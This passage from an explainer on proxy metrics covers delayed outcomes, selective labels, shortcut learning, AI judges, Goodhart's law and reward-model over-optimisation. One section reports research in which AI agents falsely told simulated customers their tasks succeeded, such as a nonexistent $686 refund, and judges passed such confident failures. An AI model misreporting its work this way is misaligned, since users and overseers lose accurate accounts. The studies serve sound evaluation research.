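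Their method starts with a prior fitted to earlier shows. The prior describes expected listening on each of the 60 days and how listening on one day relates to listening on another. As data arrives from listeners' first days with a new show, the method updates its prediction for the remaining days and tracks the uncertainty in that prediction. The prediction keeps changing until the outcome is complete, unlike a surrogate index computed once from a fixed set of signals.

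Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much listening the system loses through poor choices. Using partial outcomes multiplies the main term of this limit by e^(−V), where V measures how much information they add to the outcomes that have already matured. If partial outcomes cut the variance of the estimate of a show's true value to a quarter, this term halves.

In a simulation of choices among 200 shows, based on real listening records, a system that learned from partial outcomes did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data at once. A system that waited for full outcomes did much worse during the first 60 days. Another system used only whether the listener came back on the second day, and it kept making poor choices even after the others had improved.

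The two-month live test involved hundreds of millions of users. The control system used the same ranking formula but learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and it gave newer shows a default value. For recently released shows, using partial outcomes raised the number of discoveries per recommendation seen by nearly 30% and the resulting days of listening by more than 50%. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7% but discoveries fell slightly, so a team that measured only discoveries would have counted the change as a loss.

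These gains depend on the prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative one in simulation, the method did no better than waiting for full outcomes. They give no guarantee that past data will produce an accurate prior. If a new kind of show attracts listeners quickly and loses them in the second month, a prior fitted to older shows will overrate it until those losses begin to appear.

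### Why noisy outcomes make dense signals attractive

Even a matured outcome depends partly on luck. A machine can fail after a good repair because someone spills coffee on it, or keep working after a bad one because the employee is on leave and not using it. Averaging over many cases removes most of this noise, but collecting enough cases takes a long time when successes are rare.

Suppose one notification leads 1.0% of recipients to buy something and another leads 1.2%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a company needs about 43,000 recipients of each to tell them apart. If 20% tap on the first and 24% on the second, the relative difference is the same, but about 1,700 recipients of each are enough. Taps would let the company learn 25 times faster, provided the notification that gets more taps also leads to more purchases.

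Lee and colleagues isolated this effect in simulated data with two signals that pointed to the same best choices. The learner saw one signal on every event and the other on only 10% of events. When they trained on the whole data set, the two resulting policies had the same estimated value, because a tenth of the data was enough. When they replayed the same data step by step, so that the learner had to choose as it went, the denser signal led by 50 percentage points early on. These points appear to measure improvement over random choice, with perfect choices scoring +100%.

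The same pattern appeared in simulated data from a public toolkit. Random choice succeeded 64.1% of the time and the best possible policy 76.8%. After 18,000 rounds, the learner with the dense signal had reached 73.7% and the one with the sparse signal 69.0%. On Thumbtack's notifications, the learner with the denser signal also seemed to improve faster, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A static estimate can therefore miss a real advantage of dense signals.

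Lee and colleagues also delayed the signal by 0, 7 or 14 days. The learner received no information during the delay, and its improvement shifted later by the same amount. With a 14-day delay, it had not settled on a good policy by the end of the 60-day simulation. They estimate the time to a trustworthy result as the signal's delay, plus the time needed to collect enough updates, plus the time the final outcome takes to mature. More traffic shortens only the time needed to collect updates.

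Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has tried to replace a sparse outcome with denser signals. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted recommendations that bring people back, but returns are rare, noisy and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Among users active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, only about 4% became active on three or more days in each of the next two. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicted this change.

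Candidate signals such as clicks and light browsing across many topics were at first associated with more later activity, but relative to the number of images each person had seen, they were associated with less. Saving images and following chains of related images were associated with more later activity under both measures. In live tests, rewarding recommendations that led to this deeper activity increased successful sessions (visits with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or search) by up to 0.36%, and weekly active users by 0.1%. The increase in weekly active users is smaller but closer to what Pinterest wants, because successful sessions are themselves a measure of short-term activity.

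Wang and colleagues used another dense signal, penalising images that people opened and left within a second. The overall figures improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among non-core users, broadly the less regular ones. A visit of between half a second and a second was a less clear sign of disappointment for these users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for them removed the decline in a month-long test.

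### Outcomes of the options nobody chose

Unlike the outcomes discussed so far, the outcome of a rejected option never arrives. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have labels. If those decisions depended on how difficult each case was, simple averages over the labelled cases can be badly wrong.

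Suppose the help desk has 500 easy and 500 hard requests, and a dispatcher sends 80% of the easy ones to Team A and 80% of the hard ones to Team B. Team A's repairs last in 75% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, while Team B's repairs last in 85% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. Team B is better at both kinds of request, but Team A has the better overall record, with 335 lasting repairs out of 500 (67%) to Team B's 305 out of 500 (61%).

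Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by counting each case in inverse proportion to the probability that it received its option. Team A had a 20% chance of getting any hard request, so each hard request it handled also stands for four others that went to Team B, and counts five times:

| | Requests | Still fixed | Chance of this team | Weight | Weighted repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, easy | 400 | 300 | 80% | 1.25 | 375 |
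| Team A, hard | 100 | 35 | 20% | 5 | 175 |
| Team B, easy | 100 | 85 | 20% | 5 | 425 |
| Team B, hard | 400 | 220 | 80% | 1.25 | 275 |

The weighted totals are 550 lasting repairs per 1,000 requests for Team A and 700 for Team B, the rates each team would have achieved if it had handled every request. The desk can use the same weights when it trains the scorer, so that rare combinations of team and request count for more.

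The method needs the right assignment probabilities. If the dispatcher also judged difficulty from the employee's tone of voice without recording it, the weights will be wrong. If the dispatcher had sent every hard request to Team B, no weighting could tell us how Team A would have handled them. Always choosing the option with the higher score creates the same gap in the data, which is one reason to keep assigning a slice of requests at random.

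Small probabilities also make the estimates unstable. If Team A had received only 1% of the hard requests, it would have handled five, each with a weight of 100. One more lasting repair among those five would raise its estimated overall rate by 10 percentage points.

Filling in missing outcomes with a model's predictions gives steadier estimates than inverse-propensity weighting, but they can miss the true value. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on about 10,000 records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where the true click rate for one recommendation policy was 0.420%. The model's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, was narrow but excluded the true rate. The weighted interval included it but was about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate. A doubly robust estimate corrects the model's predictions with weighted outcomes, and is right on average if either the model or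 the probabilities used for weighting are correct. In this test, its interval also included the true rate but was still wide.

### Sharing credit among several decisions

Even a complete outcome may follow several decisions. Suppose Team A restarts a laptop on Monday, the fault returns on Wednesday, and Team B then replaces a part, which fixes the fault. If the desk labels the whole request "still fixed after 60 days", it rewards sending the request to Team A as much as sending it to Team B. Working out which decisions deserve the label is called credit assignment.

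Some systems use a fixed rule to decide which recommendations get credit for an outcome. Spotify credits a recommendation with 60 days of listening only if the user discovered the show by clicking on that recommendation. If the user doesn't click but finds the show by searching the next day, the recommendation gets no credit, even if it prompted the search. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) uses a looser rule and labels a recommendation successful if the viewer follows, chats or spends money on the channel within the next few days. If a viewer sees the channel recommended on Monday and Tuesday and follows it on Wednesday, that one follow counts as two successes.

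Other systems divide the credit. Pinterest gives a recommendation less credit for actions later in the visit, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step after the first. If γ were 0.8, an image saved one step after the recommendation would count fully, and one saved four steps after it would count 0.51. *A Probabilistic Multi-Touch Attribution Model for Online Advertising* accounts for when a customer saw each advertisement and measures the advertisement's influence by the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone converts at a given moment if they have not already.

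None of these rules shows what would have happened without a particular decision. Any of them can give a lot of credit to an advertisement shown to people who were about to buy anyway. A randomised comparison can show this, but it uses traffic and becomes impractical when there are many decisions to test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, use such comparisons at Kuaishou, where a language model proposes edits to a document that guides the tuning of the advertising system. They test several edits alongside an unchanged control group. The system gives an edit credit for beating the control and the typical edit, and deducts some for large changes. This isolates the effect of each edit, but the target outcome takes about a week to observe, so the system scores edits on a prediction from the first day's signals. They found that the relation between those signals and the seven-day outcome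 differed substantially between groups of users, and that a single predictor trained on all users mostly reflects the largest groups. The system can therefore correctly identify which edit raised the prediction and still be wrong about whether that edit improved the outcome.

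## How a trained scorer comes to rely on superficial features

Even with good labels, a developer does not choose how the scorer predicts them. Training adjusts the scorer to fit the labels as closely as possible, and the scorer can come to rely on any input that improves the fit. Counting the words in a request is much easier than working out from an employee's description what is wrong with a laptop. If short requests tend to be simple, word count will predict same-day closure quite well. When a model relies on an easy feature like this instead of the one that matters, researchers call it shortcut learning.

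### Why easy features win

Suppose half the help desk's requests are simple and half are difficult, and that 80% of the simple ones but only 20% of the difficult ones close the same day. A scorer that always classified difficulty correctly could predict same-day closure with 80% accuracy. Now suppose that 90% of short requests are simple and 90% of long ones are difficult. A scorer that used only word count could reach 74% accuracy. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so length alone provides 24 of the 30 percentage points gained by knowing difficulty perfectly.

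Noise in the label reduces the remaining gain from understanding the request. If every simple request closed the same day and no difficult one did, a scorer that understood requests would be 10 points more accurate than one that counted words (100% against 90%). If 80% of simple requests and 20% of difficult ones closed the same day, the advantage would be 6 points. At 60% and 40%, it would be only 2. Detecting a 2-point advantage takes more than 25 times as many cases as detecting a 10-point one.

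How much a model relies on a feature depends on how easily the model can extract it, as well as on how reliably it indicates the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity. They generated artificial data with two correlated features and amplified the less predictive one to make it more available. Even the best possible classifier gives some weight to both features when they are correlated, so they counted only the reliance beyond that. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. Networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the amplified feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more. With enough amplification, a network could rely more on the less predictive feature than on the more predictive one.

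*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a small neural network. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so the network has to combine them. A third input offers a shortcut because it matches the answer in most cases. The network learns this shortcut first, exponentially fast, which then hinders it from learning the real rule. If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule by itself. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would see a nearly perfect model. If exceptions instead remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule as well, without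 forgetting the shortcut.

Noisy labels do more damage when the easy feature follows the label's mistakes. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a linear model in which the label equals the true cause plus noise, and the easy feature is a noisy copy of that label, errors included. The prediction error is lowest when the true cause receives this share of the weight:

α = (noise variance of the easy feature) / (noise variance of the label + noise variance of the easy feature)

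If the variances are 4 for the easy feature and 1 for the label, the true cause gets 80% of the weight. If the label's variance rises to 16, the true cause's share falls to 20%. The model is then doing what it was trained to do, and it will fail wherever the easy feature stops following the label.

### A stroke that nobody recorded

A close fit is also misleading if the label itself records something superficial. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used logistic regression on health records to predict strokes. The strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. An injury could raise the risk of a stroke, but it is hard to see how a benign breast lump would.

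A stroke enters the records only if the patient has symptoms, seeks care and gets tested. People who have had a lump examined or a colonoscopy are people who see doctors, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have 100 strokes, but 90 are recorded in one group and only 60 in the other. A model trained on the records will rate the first group 50% riskier. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to test would then prioritise the people it already examines most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors, much as the cost label did in the hospital programme that Obermeyer later studied.

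If the help desk learns of a failed repair only when an employee complains, repairs in departments that seldom complain will seem the most durable, and the scorer will learn to use the department's name as a predictor.

### AI judges that pass fluent failures

Developers increasingly get quick labels from an AI judge, a language model that grades a piece of work. Advani (2026) tested such judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using records of AI agents handling simulated customer-service requests, where a database showed whether each task had succeeded. In 616 of 1,730 failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done. In one case, the agent said a $686 refund was on its way, but the database had no record of it.

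Advani asked five judges, under several sets of instructions, to tell these false successes from real ones. No judge's AUC exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Regardless of the outcome, they rated confidently worded transcripts 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure.

Simple detectors that counted words and word pairs did much better once Advani trained them on the true outcomes, with an AUC of about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. But a detector trained on airline requests and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, had an AUC of only about 0.69. Even with true labels, the detectors still relied on wording, because they had learned which wording went with failure in one kind of business. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20–25%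 of verdicts flipped for both detectors and judges.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used true outcomes to improve the judge's instructions instead. They had a language model repeatedly revise a generic grading rubric, each time showing it cases the judge had misgraded and their true outcomes. The final rubric included instructions to look for evidence such as tool errors and unconfirmed requests. On new customer-service cases, the judge passed 9 of 52 failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the revised one. In one of the three failures it now caught, the booking tool had rejected the payment but the agent had reported a successful booking.

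The revised rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6, which is a third fewer, not roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it. The two rubrics' verdicts differed on only those three cases, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.248). With either rubric, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 real successes, so a rule that failed every case would have been more accurate (84%) than the revised rubric (77%) or the generic one (73%). Adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric raised false passes from 9 to 17, so giving the judge true outcomes does not automatically help. The experiment used a single small model as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might benefit more or less from the same changes.

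### Routers that learned only the commonest answer

AI judges can also be too harsh. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, put 51,689 queries to four models of Google's Gemma 4 family and had an AI judge grade all 206,756 query-model pairs from 0 to 2. Two of their six sets of queries, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine), are multiple-choice tests with answer keys, so Garg and Sagtani could compare full marks from the judge with correct answers:

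| | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU the judge underrated all four models, and it underrated the best one most. On MedQA it underrated the two smaller models and overrated the two larger ones. The larger models wrote confident, well-organised medical prose that could earn full marks even when they chose the wrong letter. A router trained on these grades would send too few general-knowledge questions to the largest model and would overestimate its value for medical ones.

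Style explains only part of the disagreement. A limit on answer length cut off 65% of the MMLU responses and 57% of the MedQA ones, and a judge told to reward complete answers may reasonably mark down an unfinished one. The answer-key figures also leave out responses in which the checking program found no answer letter. Even if all of those were wrong, the largest model would have scored about 78% on MMLU, 19 points above the judge's figure.

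Garg and Sagtani then trained three routers to predict, from the query alone, the cheapest model that would earn full marks. They used 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and tested the routers on 3,000 more. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of these queries, a much larger share than the 50.3% it had across all six sets. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 13 simple features, such as query length, punctuation and question words. DistilBERT, a small language model, read the full text. The logistic regression also served as the basis for several controls:

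| What the router learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always choose the smallest model) | 79.30% |
| 13 features, logistic regression | 79.27% |
| 13 features, neural network | 79.30% |
| Full text, DistilBERT | 79.40% |
| Random numbers in place of the features | 79.30% |
| Real features with shuffled labels | 79.30% |
| Real features, with each label class given equal importance | 41.60% |

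An accuracy of 79% is unimpressive here because random numbers achieve it too. The logistic regression and the neural network correctly identified none of the queries that needed a larger model, and DistilBERT found 3.6% of those in one class and none in the other two. On medical questions, always choosing the smallest model gives 43% correct answers, while the largest would give 83%. When one MedQA question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needs, the smallest model answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents.

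The role of length is less clear. Garg and Sagtani describe the routing as triage by length. They identify length as the dominant feature using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs behind it. Yet accuracy stayed between 79.27% and 79.30% whether they removed the length features or kept only those. Both findings can be true, because a feature can have the largest influence on a score that barely varies without ever changing the router's choice. These routers' choices did not vary with any feature of the query, unlike those of some commercial routers, which do depend on its length or category.

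However, the controls do not prove that the features were useless. When Garg and Sagtani weighted each class equally, the router correctly identified an average of 31% of the cases in each class, compared with 25% for guessing. The features therefore carried a weak signal, which did not show up in plain accuracy because no query looked unusual enough to outweigh a majority class with 79% of the cases.

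Garg and Sagtani also argue that the judge's errors made the collapse worse. Their experiment cannot settle this, because they trained the routers only on Alpaca, which has no answer key. The imbalance there may reflect the judge's bias, or a small model may be good enough for most everyday instructions.

### Tests to run before deployment

A developer can run five tests on existing records before the scorer makes any decisions:

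| Test | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the training labels at random, retrain, and test on real labels | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Random features | Replace the inputs with random numbers and retrain | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Feature removal | Retrain without the suspect feature, then with only that feature | The suspect feature alone does nearly as well as all the inputs |
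| Matched pairs | Score two versions of a case that differ only in the suspect feature | The score or the choice changes |
| Accuracy within categories | Test the scorer separately on each kind of case | It predicts well overall but poorly inside each category |

None of these can establish that the label is right. For that, the developer needs true outcomes for at least some cases.

Training a scorer on shuffled labels or random features is an easy way to check whether high accuracy comes from the inputs or only from imbalanced labels. These controls should be paired with a measure that is sensitive to the rarer classes, such as the share of each class that the scorer finds. Beating both controls shows only that some input helps, and a help-desk scorer that only counted words would easily do so.

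Removing a feature shows whether the scorer needs it. If accuracy doesn't fall, the scorer may still be getting the same information from another feature. For example, it could infer a request's length from the number of commas. Advani masked the 30 words that did most to define a false success, and the detector's AUC fell by only 0.001. Training on everything except the agent's closing message still gave an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These results rule out dependence on a few telltale phrases, but the rest of the transcript also has superficial features. The developer should also count how many choices change, because a longer request may raise both teams' scores equally without changing the routing.

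Training a classifier on superficial features alone shows how well a scorer could do by relying on them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reward models, which rate language models' answers. It includes two such classifiers, one trained on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other on measures such as answer length and punctuation. If classifiers like these can pick out the preferred answers, the data contain a shortcut, though a given reward model may not be using it.

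Comparing a scorer's predictions on matched pairs, with and without a feature, directly tests whether it depends on that feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found ten superficial features in a large data set of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. One such feature was negative words, which tend to accompany contradictions. They used a language model to edit each feature out of sample sentences while keeping the meaning, then measured how the tested models' predictions changed. BERT, a widely used model, depended on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa, another widely used model, on six. Neither depended on a pattern that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, so a strong correlation is a reason to test for dependence but does not establish it.

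The edits are the test's weak point. In a check of 100, six had changed the correct answer. An edit can also alter more than the feature it targets, and Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several features at once, so their figures are upper limits for each feature. And the test covers only features that somebody thought of. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how far a reward model's preference shifts when a rewrite strips out formatting, padding or tone. It records zero sensitivity when no valid rewrite exists, so an answer that nobody could test looks the same as one that passed.

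Matched pairs can also serve as training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers without improving them, then retraining reward models on pairs in which the altered answer is labelled as worse. This reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9%, so most of the problem remained. Removing all reliance on a superficial feature is not always desirable, since the feature can carry real information about the outcome.

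Testing within categories exposes a scorer that has learned only which category a case belongs to. Suppose a help desk gets 500 password requests and 500 printer requests, and closes 90% of the password requests the same day but only 30% of the printer requests. A scorer that uses only the category predicts same-day closure with 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.81. Within either category its AUC is 0.5, because it gives every request the same score. That may be acceptable if one team is better at every printer fault. If Team A is better at paper jams and Team B at driver problems, the desk cannot use the scorer to decide which team should get a printer request. The test needs enough cases in each category for a stable AUC, and it cannot detect a shortcut, such as request length, that also works within categories.

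## What happens when decisions favour the highest scores

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some options score highly because they are good, and others because their error is large and positive. Someone who always picks the highest-scoring option will therefore usually get a good one, but its score will usually overstate its value.

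### The optimiser's curse

Value and error are independent and each have a variance of 1, so the score, which is their sum, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Because value and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, each contributes half of it on average. An option with a score of 2.18 is therefore worth 1.09 on average and overrated by the same amount.

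If the value has variance v and the error has variance e, the general rule is

expected true value = score × v / (v + e)

| Options compared | Top score | True value of the option chosen | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker is disappointed by that amount on average, even though no other choice would have been better.

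*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of choosing among tested treatments, distinguishes overestimating the chosen option's value from choosing the wrong option. With 100 options, the top score overstates the chosen option's value by 1.77. That option is worth 0.73 less than the best one, so the loss from choosing wrongly is smaller than the overestimate.

If the regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the only fault, the average value of the chosen option never falls as the number of options grows. A person who compares 1,000 options gets a better one, on average, than a person who compares 100, so nobody has a reason to stop optimising.

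Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull noisier scores further towards the average. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, a new notification scores 3.0 with an error variance of 4, and an old one scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The correction reduces the new notification's score to 0.6 and the old one's to 2.0. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues developed a correction of this kind at Meta, where experiments that lead to a launch often overstate the benefit (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026).

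### Errors with heavy tails

The true value stops rising if large errors are common enough. A distribution has light tails if extreme values quickly become rare, as in the normal distribution, and heavy tails if they stay fairly common.

Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Someone accepts only options that score above a threshold t. A good option passes if its error is above t − 1, and a bad one passes if its error is above t. The table shows the share of accepted options that are good for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

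| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

To score above 10, a good option needs an error above 9 and a bad option needs an error above 10. With normal errors, an error above 9 is thousands of times more common than one above 10, so almost everything that scores above 10 is good. With exponential errors, good options are about 2.7 times as likely to pass as bad ones at any threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't raise the proportion of good options among those that pass. With power-law errors, an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as common as one above 10, so a score above 10 is mostly the result of a huge error and is weak evidence that the option is good.

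*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effect of optimising a score depends on how its errors are distributed. In the weak version of Goodhart's law, which applies to exponential errors, further optimisation is useless but not harmful. In the strong version, scores and true values become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and further optimisation does harm. With power-law errors, the average true value of the chosen options first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls sharply and ends at the average for options chosen at random. If the true values have heavier tails than the errors, however, the score becomes more reliable at the top.

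A high overall correlation between score and value gives little protection against power-law errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the accepted share falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. This threshold is roughly half of all options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Accepting only the top 1% without falling below the threshold would require a correlation of 0.99995.

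Independent errors can undo the benefit of selection, but on average they cannot make it worse than random choice, because a higher true value never makes an option less likely to pass. Selection can do worse than random choice when errors depend on the true value. Suppose true values and errors both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the correlation between them is −0.8, so that worse options tend to have errors that raise their scores. Even if true values and errors are jointly normal, the expected true value is minus one-third of the score, so an option that scores 3 is worth −1 on average. The surrogate paradox at the help desk has this form, since the team with the less durable repairs gets the higher score.

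El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the harm has no limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but enormous errors, though rare, are most common for the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example with dependent errors, in which the true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The thickness of the tail therefore determines the outcome only if the errors are independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi also use the labels differently. They reserve "strong" for a fall to the minimum, so they class independent power-law errors as weak.

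In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommender learns a user's taste from feedback over 100 rounds, while its recommendations shift that taste. The satisfaction measure used to choose the recommender's settings underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. True satisfaction was 56,539 under the best setting, but only 986 under the setting with the highest measured satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the example suggestive rather than compelling, because they invented both the user and the error.

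Evidence on the tails of real scorers is limited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models for language models. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model, but ambiguous on random strings. The smaller model's scores on random strings were roughly normal. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors not to be independent of quality.

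### Value that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do harm even if everything it measures is measured accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Because resources are limited, an optimiser eventually can raise the measured attributes only by lowering the others.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose both start at 3, and the optimiser raises them together while taking equally from diversity and well-being, neither of which can fall below zero:

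| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement is worthwhile at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. As the optimiser continues, it gives up more for each gain in the proxy, losing 2 points of diversity and well-being for the last 0.14 points of proxy.

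Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such incomplete proxy eventually does harm if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, as happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the optimiser uses. Neth's department, which raised its publication count at the expense of its research, illustrates the same mechanism.

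### Cases outside the training range

Selecting strongly for high scores also picks out the rare cases in which the scorer is badly wrong. Training a language model to score highly can move its answers outside the range the scorer learned from. The score for such answers depends mostly on superficial features, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind that always gets the top score but is worth −3. The other answers follow the model with normal errors. A developer who tests the scorer on a few hundred random answers will probably see no problem. The risk depends on how many answers the system compares before choosing one:

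| Answers compared | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Average true value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |

The scorer is the same in every row, but the system that compares 1,000 answers does worse than one that picks at random.

Choosing the option with the highest predicted benefit can fail even after careful validation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a company uses a predictive model to choose a treatment level. The model is accurate and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the company evaluates its choice on data it did not use to make that choice. The predicted benefit is comparable to that of the best possible treatment, but the real benefit is zero. This happens because the model is accurate where data are plentiful,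 and optimisation selects a treatment level for which data are sparse. The example is stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many inputs can behave similarly.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

To measure how true quality changes under increasing pressure, researchers need a scale for the pressure. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of each choice before and after optimisation:

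KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original probability of choosing x, and P(x) is the probability after optimisation. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If the help desk used to split requests evenly between its two teams and now sends all of them to Team A, the divergence is 1 × log(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n sampling optimises a language model's output by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 3.6 for 100. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model repeatedly so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

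Gao and colleagues measured both in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained proxy scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

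Writing d for the square root of the divergence, and setting the reward of the original model to zero, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy and the method. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

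With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is d(1 − 0.25d):

| d | Divergence in nats | Answers compared | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain declines slowly as the number of answers increases past the optimum. A system that compared 150 times the optimal number would still keep three-quarters of the maximum gain.

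Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before doing harm. A larger language model started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in reward mainly to answers outside the proxy's training range.

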